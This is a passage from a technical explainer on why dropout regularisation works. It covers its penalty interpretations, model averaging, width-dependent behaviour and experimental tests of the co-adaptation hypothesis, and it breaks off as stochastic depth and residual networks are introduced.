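### Classification and rare features

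Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the calculation to generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. In all of them, dropout on the inputs adds a penalty that depends on the inputs and weights but not on the correct answers. For logistic regression with two classes, the penalty is approximately

½ × q/(1 − q) × the sum, over examples i and inputs j, of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × xᵢⱼ² × wⱼ²,

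where pᵢ is the predicted probability of one of the classes. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for an undecided prediction of 0.5, 0.09 for 0.9 and about 0.01 for 0.99. A large weight is therefore cheap if its input is usually zero and the model makes confident predictions whenever it is not. Many words in document classification fit this description, since they are rare but say a lot about the topic.

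To test this, Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases that had an active useful feature, compared with 66% for weight decay. Over all test cases, accuracy was 55% with dropout and 53% with weight decay. Because calculating the penalty doesn't require labels, the group could also estimate it from unlabelled documents, which improved their results on film reviews.

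According to a footnote in the paper, dropout favours rare, informative features only when they are "positively co-adapted with other features", so that together they produce confident predictions. This complicates the view that dropout discourages co-adaptation, because it does not put features at a disadvantage for working together when they all support the same prediction.

*On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) made this distinction precise by working with the exact penalty for logistic regression, since the approximation can be poor for large weights. If only one weight is non-zero, its penalty never exceeds q × ln 2, or about 0.35 at a drop rate q of 0.5, however large the weight becomes, whereas a weight decay penalty would grow without limit. Two weights whose contributions agree in sign also have a bounded penalty, and raising the smaller one can reduce it.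 But if the contributions have opposite signs on some example, the penalty grows without limit as the two weights grow together.

The weights (1, −1) in the two-unit example have that opposing pattern whenever the noise outweighs the signal or has the same sign. Helmbold and Long suggest that dropout limits co-adaptation by discouraging large contributions that cancel while allowing those that reinforce one another.

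The same preference can do harm when good predictions require units that disagree. Helmbold and Long constructed a dataset in which the first feature indicates the right class 90% of the time. Each of the other features is right only slightly more than half the time, but a majority of them is always right. With a drop rate of 0.5 and an even number of features above 125, dropout relies too much on the first feature and misclassifies at least 10% of cases, while sufficiently mild weight decay classifies every case correctly. Helmbold and Long also constructed datasets on which dropout makes no errors and weight decay does, so neither penalty is better in general.

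### Dropout penalties in deep networks

Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, showed that the dropout penalty behaves differently from weight decay in deep ReLU networks trained on squared error. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing another's by ten, with the biases adjusted to match, leaves the output under every mask and the dropout penalty unchanged, but it can change the weight-decay penalty enormously. Small weights can also produce a large output after many layers, and the dropout penalty can then grow exponentially with depth while the weight-decay penalty grows roughly linearly.

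The penalty can be negative. In one example, inputs of 1 and −1 feed two ReLUs through weights of 1, and the output unit adds the results. The target is 8, but the full network outputs 0, for a squared error of 64. When dropout removes only the negative input, both ReLUs become active and the output is 8. Over all masks at a drop rate of 0.5, the average error is 54, so the penalty is −10. With a target of 0, the penalty would be +6. In a deep network, the penalty therefore depends on the labels, unlike in the models that Wager's group analysed.

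The paper's most direct challenge to the co-adaptation account is a proof that dropout can itself create dependence between hidden units. In the proof, the network must output 1 when all inputs are 1 and 0 when all are 0. Positive weights are enough for this, but dropout changes the number of surviving inputs from step to step, which makes the output vary. Hidden units with negative weights can reduce this variation. One unit responds to the first input, another to the second only if the first is missing, another to the third only if the first two are missing, and so on. As long as any input survives, exactly one unit in the group responds.

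These units are useful only as a group. They cancel the noise that dropout adds, and the data do not require them. Helmbold and Long proved that with more than 18 inputs and a wide enough network, every optimal solution under dropout includes negative weights. They then trained 1,000 small networks with and without dropout from the same starting weights. The network trained with dropout had more negative weights in 584 cases, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78, so training in practice matches the theorem only loosely.

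Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, tested how well weight decay can imitate dropout in trained networks. After training with dropout, the slope of the ordinary training error is generally not zero, because dropout has pulled the weights away from the minima of that error. In MNIST networks of various widths and depths, even the best-fitting strength of weight decay accounted for only a small part of this slope. Retraining from the same starting weights with that weight decay instead of dropout did not reproduce dropout's test performance. However, they used a single strength for all weights, so the experiment does not rule out a penalty that depends on the data.

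### Averaging over thinned networks

The other early explanation was that the full network approximates the combined prediction of all the thinned networks. The match is exact when the network has one hidden layer, dropout is applied only to that layer, the output is a softmax, and the predictions are combined by a geometric mean. A softmax converts a score for each class into a probability by taking exponentials and dividing each by their total. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the probabilities.

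The logarithm of a softmax probability is the class's score minus a term that is the same for every class. Averaging these logarithms over masks therefore gives the average score minus a common term, which disappears when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. Each score is a weighted sum of hidden activations, so its average over masks is the score that the rescaled network computes.

A normalized geometric mean can differ substantially from an arithmetic mean. Suppose two classes have equal scores until one unit adds 4 to the correct class's score, and half of the masks remove that unit. The thinned networks give the correct class a probability of 0.98 with the unit and 0.50 without it, for an arithmetic mean of 0.74. The rescaled network adds 2 to the score and gives a probability of 0.88, which is the normalized geometric mean.

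For these simple networks, the averaging and penalty accounts of dropout measure the same quantity. The usual error measure for classifiers is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In this example, the two thinned networks have an average error of 0.36, and the rescaled network has an error of 0.13. The difference, 0.23, is what the full network gains from averaging at test time. It is also the dropout penalty, which is defined as the average error under dropout minus the error without it.

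With more hidden layers, the effects of masks in the lower layers pass through non-linear functions, and the rescaled network only approximates the average over masks. According to Helmbold and Long, Pierre Baldi and Peter Sadowski showed in 2013 that the full network's output is the exact mean over masks in purely linear networks, and related it to geometric means in non-linear ones. The same year, David Warde-Farley and colleagues computed the exact geometric mean in ReLU networks small enough to try every mask, and found that the rescaled network approximated it closely.

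Averaging over thinned networks explains part of dropout's benefit without appealing to dependence between units. It is less useful for explaining why the shared weights turn out well, since the thinned networks are not trained separately and their errors are not independent.

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave the average a Bayesian interpretation in 2016. Li and colleagues summarise it as saying that dropout can be interpreted as an approximation to the posterior, the distribution over weight settings that a Bayesian neural network averages over. Practitioners leave dropout on at test time, run the same input many times, and use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The main objection is that this spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a model has learned to multiply its input by 1. At a drop rate of 0.5, its prediction for an input of 1 is either 0 or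 2, whether it learned from ten examples or ten million, whereas a true posterior would narrow with more data. Lowering the drop rate as the dataset grows would help, but ordinary dropout does not do this automatically. The objection applies to the uncertainty estimates, not to the accuracy of the full network.

### Redundant units and low rank

A linear network with one hidden layer has no non-linear functions, which makes an exact analysis possible. Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, studied the closely related problem of writing a matrix as a product of two others. Each column of the factors plays the role of a hidden unit, with u as its incoming and v as its outgoing weight vector. They proved that dropping columns at random adds a penalty of

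q/(1 − q) × the sum, over units, of |u|² × |v|²,

where |u| is the length of u.

Splitting a unit into identical copies lowers this penalty. A unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 multiplies its input by 6. At a drop rate of 0.5, its penalty is 4 × 9 = 36. If two identical units replace it, with both weights divided by √2, together they still multiply the input by 6, but each adds only 2 × 4.5 = 9 to the penalty, for a total of 18. With ten copies and both weights divided by √10, the total is 3.6.

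Dropout here spreads the same work over many units, as the analogy with small conspiracies would suggest, so the network no longer depends on any one unit. But because the units are copies, dropout also increases the correlation between them.

Duplication does not make the learned function more complicated. One measure of a linear function's complexity is its rank, the number of independent patterns it uses. The nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of those patterns, is a common substitute that is easier to minimise. With d units, the dropout penalty cannot fall below q/(1 − q) × (nuclear norm)²/d. The penalty therefore favours functions with a small nuclear norm, but less strongly as the network gets wider.

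Cavazza and colleagues raise the drop rate with the number of units to keep the pressure toward low rank constant. If the keep probability is 0.5 for one unit, it is 0.1 for nine. *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017) reports that this adaptive rate recovered low-rank matrices from noisy data, while a fixed rate did not. According to Li and colleagues, Mianjy and colleagues established a similar link to the nuclear norm for linear neural networks in 2018. At a fixed drop rate, a wide enough network can avoid most of the penalty by duplicating its units, so the common description of dropout as a low-rank method needs qualification.

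### Separating the penalty from the noise

All these penalties describe the training loss averaged over every possible mask. In practice, training samples the masks, which adds noise to the updates. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separated the explicit effect of changing the average loss from the implicit effect of the noise.

Averaging the slopes over k masks for each example, instead of using one mask, leaves the penalty unchanged and divides the variance of the mask noise by k. If only the penalty mattered, k would not affect the results. The experiments used LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, and two small text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. They measured performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Perplexity on held-out text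 rose steadily as k increased, though even with 32 masks it was lower than without dropout. Adding artificial noise of the right size and shape restored the performance of ordinary dropout.

Wei and colleagues then replaced dropout altogether. Their explicit penalty measures how sensitive the output is to small random changes in the hidden activations. It gives the most weight to words to which the model assigns an intermediate probability, by the same p(1 − p) factor as in logistic regression. These are the best perplexities on Penn Treebank:

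| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | About 120 |
| Tuned weight decay | 112.0 |
| Sensitivity penalty with all words weighted equally | 108.8 |
| Sensitivity penalty weighted by p(1 − p) | 84.5 |
| The same penalty plus artificial noise | 73.0 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |

On this task, the penalty provides about three quarters of dropout's improvement, and the noise provides most of the rest. The failure of the equally weighted version shows that the benefit depends on which outputs the penalty stabilises, not on general stability alone. The replacement took about three times as long to run as dropout, so it is mainly useful for explaining dropout.

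The noise stopped helping when there was more data. The group trained a Transformer-XL, a language model that relates each word to many earlier ones, on the roughly 103 million words and symbols of WikiText-103. The perplexity was 29.5 without dropout, 23.4 with one mask per example, 23.1 with two or four masks, and 24.1 with the sensitivity penalty alone. On a fifth of the data, the perplexity was 46.1 with one mask and 47.4 with four, so the noise still helped a little.

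The sensitivity penalty includes the harm from co-adaptation as a special case. When two large contributions cancel, a small change to either one affects the output, so the penalty is high. But the penalty also applies to a single influential unit with no partner, so dropout's success in these experiments is not evidence of how much co-adaptation the networks contained.

### Narrow and wide networks

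The balance between these effects depends on the width of the network. In a very narrow network, dropout can remove every unit in a layer, which leaves no path from input to output. Devlin and Sanders (2025) showed in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* that this becomes a problem when the width grows no faster than the logarithm of the depth. With ten units per layer and a drop rate of 0.5, a layer loses all its units once in 1,024 draws on average. In a network of 1,000 layers, at least one is empty about 62% of the time. With 20 units per layer, this happens about 0.1% of the time. Devlin and Sanders leave open whether this matters in practice.

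Wide networks have the opposite problem, because removing units at random barely changes the output. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, analysed networks whose output is the average of n hidden units' contributions. If each contribution is about 1 and the drop rate is 0.5, dropout adds a variance of 1/n to the output, or 0.01 with 100 units and 0.00025 with 4,000. For squared error, this variance is the penalty dropout adds to the expected loss, so at a fixed drop rate the penalty vanishes as the network widens.

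The penalty persists only if the number of remaining units stays fixed as the network gets wider. If ten units remain out of 4,000, inverted dropout multiplies each one's activation by 400, and the updates to its weights grow accordingly. To keep the steps from becoming too large, the learning rate must be at most of order 1/n, where n is the network's width, which would make training impractically slow in a very wide network.

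Two quantities determine the behaviour in the limit of infinite width. One is the learning rate divided by the keep probability, which sets the step size of a surviving unit. The other is the expected number of survivors. Together they give five phases:

| Survivors per step | Learning rate as width grows | Effect of dropout in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of units | Stays fixed | Random thinning of gradients, in separate steps |
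| A growing number but a shrinking fraction | Shrinks in proportion to the keep probability | Random thinning of gradients, in continuous time |
| A growing number | Shrinks faster than the keep probability | None; the same as training without dropout |
| A fixed number | Shrinks faster than 1/n | The penalty |
| A fixed number | Shrinks in proportion to 1/n | The penalty, random thinning and noise in the predictions |

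Chizat and colleagues proved the limits for the first four phases and gave an informal argument for the last. Ordinary settings, with a fixed drop rate and learning rate, correspond to the first phase. In that phase, dropout is equivalent to computing the prediction and all the gradients with every unit present, then discarding a random share of the updates and scaling up the rest.

Such thinning may help because a few units can take steps that would be unstable if all units took them at once. The curvature of the error often depends mainly on the average movement of the units. If that average stays small enough, the error still falls even when individual units move a long way.

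An experiment on two classes of MNIST digits supports the theory at a realistic width of 4,000 hidden ReLUs. Applying dropout only to the updates gave almost the same performance as ordinary dropout and the same early speed-up. Also applying dropout to the predictions, with independently drawn masks, did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. Ordinary dropout uses the same mask for both, and this accounted for the remaining difference in performance. The penalty arises from that shared mask, so the penalty still had a small effect at this width.

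The thinning phases are a serious difficulty for the co-adaptation explanation. The 2012 argument requires a unit's partners to be missing when the network computes the slopes, but they are always present if dropout affects only the updates. In the two-unit example, both slopes are zero at (1, −1), and discarding or enlarging a zero slope leaves it at zero, so thinning alone would leave the co-adapted solution in place.

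It is uncertain how far this conclusion extends. The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, squared error and outputs that average over many small contributions, whereas practical networks have many layers and often a different scaling. The Transformer-XL results are evidence against extending it, because averaging over several masks did no harm and the explicit penalty alone came within 0.7 perplexity points of dropout. Most of dropout's benefit can evidently come from the penalty even in a large network.

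## Tests of the co-adaptation explanation, 2014 to 2025

Dropout could in theory improve generalisation, meaning performance on new data, whether or not it breaks up co-adaptation, so only measurements can test the explanation. A full test would measure co-adaptation, check that dropout reduces it, and check that this reduction causes the improvement. Hinton's group judged the first two by eye. Later researchers used numerical measures, but of correlation, robustness to damage, memorisation or interactions, which are related to co-adaptation but not the same thing.

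### Feature pictures and sparse activations

Each first-layer unit of a digit classifier has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as an image. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues displayed them for networks with two layers of 500 units. The features learned with dropout looked like pen strokes, while those learned without it were hard to interpret. They took this as confirmation that dropout improves generalisation by making features less co-adapted.

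In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. They trained the autoencoders on MNIST digits, with a single hidden layer of 256 ReLUs. No single unit seemed to detect anything meaningful without dropout, but with a drop rate of 0.5, the units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. The group concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations and that this is "probably the main reason" it lowers test error.

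But the two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so any difference in dependence between units shown in the pictures did not make one generalise better than the other. Co-adaptation could still harm networks that overfit more, but these pictures are not evidence that it does.

Cogswell and colleagues reran the experiment and found that the pictures also depend on the starting weights. With a common initialization method, the features learned without dropout looked like noise, as they had in 2014. With much smaller starting weights (a standard deviation of 0.001), the features showed faint outlines of digits. Some of the noise in the original pictures may therefore be left over from the start of training. Dropout's penalty on large weights could remove that noise even if the units never depended on one another.

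The other early evidence was sparsity, which means that only a few units respond strongly to any one image. On a batch of test images, the mean activation was about 2.0 without dropout and 0.7 with it. The lower mean alone is weak evidence, because dividing each ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 3 would reduce a mean of 2.0 to about 0.7 without changing the network's output. But the dropout autoencoder also had a sharp peak of activations at zero, which rescaling cannot produce, so its units did respond more selectively. Selective units can still be co-adapted, though, since two units that respond only to the digit 7 could correct each other's mistakes on images of that digit.

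### Penalising correlation directly

Cogswell and colleagues had found that overfitting and the covariance between hidden units fall together. To test whether one causes the other, they added a penalty called DeCov to the training error. DeCov squares the covariance across the batch for each pair of units in a layer, then adds up the results. In the two-unit example, the outputs s + n and n have a covariance of 1 in training, so the penalty is 1. DeCov changes what the units compute but does not change how the next layer combines them.

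One experiment deliberately used training data in which two digits were correlated. Each image contained two MNIST digits side by side, and the network had to name both using one shared layer of 500 hidden units. In training, a left digit from 0 to 4 always appeared with a right digit from 5 to 9, while a left digit from 5 to 9 could appear with any right digit. In the test images, the two digits were unrelated, so a network that had learned to use the left digit as a clue to the right one would make extra mistakes.

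Averaged over four runs, accuracy on the right digit was 96.75% without either method, 97.39% with dropout and 97.99% with DeCov. Weight decay did not help. DeCov beat dropout by 0.6 percentage points on the right digit but only 0.3 on the left, which was harder to guess from its neighbour in training. Penalising covariance therefore seems to reduce reliance on a known coincidence in the training data, and dropout seems to do the same to a lesser extent.

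On ordinary image classification, the results were mixed. These are accuracies on held-out images:

| Task | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 75.24% | 77.45% | 79.72% | 79.75% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 77.38% | 79.93% | 81.63% | 81.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52% | 43.55% | 40.34% | 45.10% |
| ImageNet, fully convolutional network | 58.67% | 58.95% | 58.85% | 59.08% |

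On CIFAR-10, DeCov did better than dropout, and adding dropout to DeCov barely improved the results, as expected if dropout worked by reducing correlation and DeCov reduced it more. On CIFAR-100, however, dropout did better than DeCov and the combination did best, so dropout must also have helped in some other way.

In AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, dropout reduced the covariance between units much less than DeCov did. Yet dropout alone usually had the best validation accuracy, a couple of points above DeCov when the images were large. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that dropout works mainly by reducing covariance, because DeCov should then have been more accurate.

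There are also two problems with the measurements. The first is that the measure of overfitting, the gap between training and test accuracy, also shrinks when training accuracy falls. In the small CIFAR-10 network, DeCov narrowed the gap by 15.7 points, from 24.8 to 9.1, but about 11 of those points came from lower training accuracy and only 4.5 from higher test accuracy.

Second, covariance depends on the size of the activations. If every activation shrinks to 35% of its size, as the mean did in the 2014 autoencoder, every covariance shrinks to about 12%, although the correlations stay the same. This could explain some of the fall in covariance under dropout. DeCov probably does more than shrink the weights, since weight decay gave little improvement at any strength.

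### Cutting networks and deleting units

Another way to look for dependence is to damage a trained network. Yosinski and colleagues cut a network between its middle layers and found that its accuracy dropped, which is the best-known evidence that co-adaptation exists. The test was a control for a study of transfer, in which they moved the lower layers of one network into another that had to learn 500 different classes.

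When the first three, four or five transferred layers were kept fixed, most of the loss in accuracy came from separating co-adapted layers. With six or seven fixed, most of it came from features that were too specific to the original classes. When the transferred layers were trained further, the new network was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch. The study did not compare networks with and without dropout, so it does not show whether dropout prevents co-adaptation between layers.

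Deleting units resembles dropout more closely. Researchers remove more and more units from a trained network and record how fast its accuracy falls. A network trained with dropout should withstand this well, at least up to the drop rate used in training, because units were dropped at every training step. What happens beyond that rate is less clear.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) describes how dropout could fail to protect a network when more units are removed than during training. A "direction" is a pattern of activity in a layer, in the simplest case the activation of one unit. A network could keep just enough copies of each important direction to withstand the drop rate used in training, and still rely heavily on those directions. Suppose it has ten copies of a unit. At a drop rate of 0.5, all ten are dropped together about once in 1,000 steps, so training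 rarely penalises the network for relying on that unit. Deleting 90% of the units at random after training removes all ten copies about 35% of the time.

In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues considered and dismissed the possibility that a network could adapt to dropout by copying units. They argued that copying is a poor defence against dropout, just as repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line, because better codes exist. But Cavazza's group later proved that copying does lower the dropout penalty in linear networks. A network can therefore become robust to missing units without any unit learning something more useful on its own.

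The 2018 paper also compared convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and variance over each training batch. The networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to deletion. Batch normalisation removes no units, and its inventors did not design it to prevent co-adaptation. A network can therefore become robust to deletion without dropout or any other removal of units during training.

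### Fitting random labels

If overfitting comes from co-adaptation to coincidences in the training set, the hardest test for dropout is a dataset in which only coincidences link inputs to labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues created such a dataset in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by giving each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images a random label. The labels stayed fixed across epochs, so a network could memorise them, but it could learn nothing that would help with new images.

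*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, on the classical view, a network that generalises well because it is limited to simple functions should fail to fit random labels. The convolutional network Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of them without any regulariser, 87.81% with weight decay, and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout. Adding dropout to weight decay therefore did not reduce memorisation in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues did not retune the settings for random labels, and this was the only network they tested with dropout, so the small increase when dropout was added may mean nothing.

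"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) concluded that explicit regularisers such as dropout can improve generalisation but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Trained on the true labels without regularisers, Inception V3 classified 59.80% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Randomly altering the training images raised this to 72.95%, and adding dropout and weight decay raised it to 77.84%. Regularisation helped, but most of the network's ability to generalise did not come from it.

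*Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports a similar result for stronger dropout. A fully connected network could still fit random labels on MNIST, and convolutional networks could fit them on CIFAR-10, with a drop rate of 0.5 on all fully connected layers.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones, using drop rates from 0 to 0.9 and a range of strengths for weight decay and for random noise in the inputs or hidden units. For each setting, they compared how many random labels the network had fitted by the end of training with how well the network trained on true labels did on validation images.

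Dropout gave the best trade-off of any single method, because it could limit how well the network fit random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Combining it with training on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool the network, worked even better. Arpit and colleagues describe dropout as controlling the speed of memorisation, which helps to reconcile their result with the others. A network may eventually fit random labels despite moderate dropout, but if dropout slows memorisation more than it slows the learning of real patterns, the network will have memorised less by the time training ends.

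This slowdown is useful because networks learn shared patterns first and individual exceptions later. When Arpit and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, and then fell. Slowing the second stage therefore protects what the network learned in the first.

None of these experiments measured dependence between units. A network can memorise a label with one specialised unit or with many redundant copies, and neither is co-adaptation in the sense of the 2014 dropout paper. Networks with dropout can still fit random labels, and dropout can slow memorisation, but neither result shows whether dropout prevented co-adaptation. Dropout is also not the only regulariser that can limit memorisation, since weight decay kept AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

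### Co-adaptation as interaction

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, proposed a definition that allows exact calculations and argued that most complex co-adaptations are interaction effects. An interaction of order k is the part of a function that depends on k variables together and that no function of fewer variables can reproduce. For example, one switch alone gives no clue about whether two switches are in the same position. The product x₁x₂ of two independent variables with mean zero is the same kind of interaction.

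Suppose dropout removes each input with probability q. The product of k inputs is then zero unless all k survive. Each survives with probability 1 − q, independently of the others, so the chance that all of them survive is

(1 − q) × (1 − q) × … × (1 − q) = (1 − q)ᵏ.

Without rescaling, the average value of the product shrinks by this factor. Lengerich and colleagues proved a similar result for weight updates. The part of an update that comes from an interaction of order k shrinks by a factor of (1 − q)ᵏ on average, so the network learns high-order interactions more slowly. When dropout is applied to a hidden layer, k is the number of interacting units in that layer.

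Their argument for why this helps is that the number of possible interactions grows quickly with k, and so does the chance that one of them fits the training data by coincidence. These are the figures for 25 inputs at a drop rate of 0.5:

| Variables in the interaction | Chance that all survive | Possible groups | Groups × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 300 | 75 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 12,650 | 791 |

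(The paper's text gives 12.5% for four variables, but that is the value for three.) Lengerich and colleagues write that the two rates effectively cancel. In the last column, however, high-order interactions still outnumber the others after the discount, so at this drop rate the two cancel only in part.

Inverted dropout has an effect in the same direction, though the calculation differs. At a drop rate of q = 0.5, it doubles each surviving input, so a product of four inputs is 16 times its true value in one step out of 16, on average, and zero otherwise. The product's average is now correct, but its variance is 15 times the square of its true value, compared with 3 times for a product of two inputs and 1 time for a single input. Noise this large penalizes the network for relying on a high-order interaction. The factor for a single input is q/(1 − q), which also appears in the penalty for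 linear regression.

To measure interactions in trained networks, the group fitted decision trees to the networks' predictions. They started with trees that could use only one variable, then fitted trees with up to two variables to what the first trees left unexplained, and so on. The amount each stage explained gave the strength of interactions of that order.

The first experiment used 1,500 examples, each with 25 random numbers as inputs and noise as the target, so any effect in the network was overfitting. In networks with three hidden layers of 32 units, dropout on either the inputs or the hidden units reduced these spurious effects, especially high-order ones. Weight decay had only a modest influence on interactions, and when it was strong enough to matter, the networks tended to produce the same output for every input.

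With 128 units per layer, dropout on the inputs still worked, but dropout on the hidden units had little effect. This fits the theory that unit dropout at a fixed dropout rate weakens as networks get wider. The result is also a serious limitation, because the 2012 explanation was about hidden units, and practical networks are usually much wider than 128 units.

Two further experiments tested whether a lower drop rate is better when the interactions are real. The group added k random features and a new class to 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. A post belonged to the new class if all k features were above 0.5. According to the paper's text, the best drop rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. The accuracies hardly support such a precise trend, because for k = 3 they lay between 0.39 and 0.41 at every drop rate from 0 to 0.5, with standard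 deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

In the second experiment, networks predicted demand for shared bicycles in New York, which depends on combinations of variables such as the hour and the day of the week. Predictions were best without dropout, and high drop rates made them worse. Real interactions between such variables could explain this, but so could the large dataset, because dropout tends to help less when there is plenty of data.

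Interactions also do not capture one important kind of co-adaptation. In the two-unit example, the harmful prediction is unit 1's output minus unit 2's output. This is a sum of two separate effects, so it contains no interaction between the units, even though unit 2 is useless without unit 1. The results of Lengerich and colleagues therefore support the idea that dropout discourages complicated joint dependence, especially on inputs, but do not show whether it stops units from cancelling each other's errors.

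### A model with measurable correlation

In ordinary networks, changes in correlation are hard to separate from dropout's other effects. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, avoided this problem by studying a network simple enough to describe with exact equations. The training labels are the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network plus random noise. A "student" network with more hidden units learns to imitate the teacher. In the main example, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, and the student's output is the sum of its two activations. Training changes only the weights into the hidden units.

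The weights of each student unit then have a signal part, which points in the same direction as the teacher's weights, and a noise part, which is at right angles to the signal and comes from the training examples. When the student combines the two units, their noise partly averages out if it is unrelated, but not if it is identical. If the noise in each unit has a variance of 1, the noise in their average has a variance of 0.5 when unrelated and 1 when identical.

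Mori and Mignacco measure this overlap as the dot product of the two noise parts, divided by the lengths of the full weight vectors. Without dropout, both units learn from every example and pick up much the same noise. With dropout, each unit learns only when it is present, so early in training the squared length of its noise part grows in proportion to the keep probability, 1 − q. The overlap grows only when both units are present, so it is proportional to (1 − q)². The ratio of the overlap to the squared length is therefore 1 − q, which means a higher drop rate makes the units' noise less alike.

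With a drop rate of 0.32 and moderate label noise, dropout sharply reduced the overlap and lowered the error on new data. It also made the student's weights less similar to the teacher's, because each unit received fewer updates. The drop rate therefore has to balance a weaker signal against less correlated noise. A simulation with 50,000 inputs closely matched the equations.

The best balance depends on the label noise. A wrong label pushes every unit that is present towards the same mistake, so the benefit of training the units apart grows with the noise, while noisier labels do nothing to speed up the learning of the signal. For the start of training with a learning rate of 1, Mori and Mignacco's formula gives these values:

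| Standard deviation of the label noise | Best drop rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.66 |

This is the clearest case in which dropout lowers a measured dependence and the lower dependence reduces the error, because the overlap appears directly in the formula for the error. The dependence differs from the one Srivastava and colleagues described, in which one unit corrects another's mistake. Here the units make the same mistake, and the remedy is to make their mistakes different.

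The benefit of dropout also depends on the learning rate. When the learning rate and drop rate are tuned together for the start of training, the best drop rate is zero at any level of label noise. In the two-unit case, the best learning rate is 0.75 without label noise and about 0.19 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Smaller steps pick up less noise, so dropout has less to separate. Later in training, a drop rate of about 0.07 helps slightly even when the learning rate is very small and the labels are exact.

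Too much dropout can keep units from learning different things. When the teacher and student networks have the same number of units, each student unit at first resembles all the teacher's units equally. Without dropout, the student units eventually specialise, each matching mainly one teacher unit. Above a critical drop rate, they never specialise. Dropout then makes the units' noise less alike but keeps their signals the same, which is almost the opposite of the varied, individually useful features in the 2014 pictures.

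The model uses a new example at every step, so the student cannot memorise its training set. Mori and Mignacco leave repeated use of the same examples to future work. Their results concern noise from individual updates, whereas Hinton's group introduced dropout for networks trained on the same images thousands of times.

### The best schedule in the model

In a second paper, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025), Mignacco and Mori let the drop rate change during training. They used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, to find the schedule with the lowest final error. The model again had one teacher unit and two student units.

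The best schedules start with no dropout and then raise the drop rate gradually. At first, both units quickly become more like the teacher, so dropping either would waste useful updates. Once that improvement levels off, reducing the correlation between their noise parts becomes worthwhile. With noisier labels, the phase without dropout is shorter and the drop rate then rises more steeply. With little label noise, the drop rate stays close to zero throughout.

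These schedules resemble one that other researchers had proposed by trial and error, in which dropout increases over time. But Mignacco and Mori calculated them for a learning rate fixed at 1, and the first paper had shown how much the value of dropout depends on the learning rate. The second paper gives another reason for caution, because the best order of easy and hard training examples also depended on whether the learning rate was fixed. With a fixed rate, the best order was easy, hard, then easy again. When the rate could change as well, the best order was from easy to hard.

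## Stochastic depth and drop-path, 2016 to 2018

In 2016, two research groups extended random removal from single units to larger parts of a network. Stochastic depth skips whole blocks of layers, and drop-path removes some of the parallel paths that meet at a join. Both seemed to reduce overfitting on small image datasets, but only drop-path was designed to prevent co-adaptation.

### Residual connections

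Stochastic depth and drop-path both came out of efforts to train very deep networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding layers to an ordinary convolutional network eventually made it worse, even on the training data. On ImageNet, a plain network had a validation error of 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also had a higher training error, which overfitting cannot explain. It could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input through unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

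A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x), so the next block receives x + F(x). If a block has nothing useful to add, it only has to output zero, which is easier than learning to copy its input, as a plain layer would have to. With residual connections, the error fell from 27.88% with 18 layers to 25.03% with 34. Because x also bypasses the block, x still reaches the next block if this one is removed.

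Residual connections did not prevent overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1% but a test error of 7.93%. A network with 110 layers had a similar training error and an average test error of 6.61%. Kaiming He and colleagues blamed overfitting for the deeper network's higher test error and suggested that stronger regularisation might help.

### The skip rule

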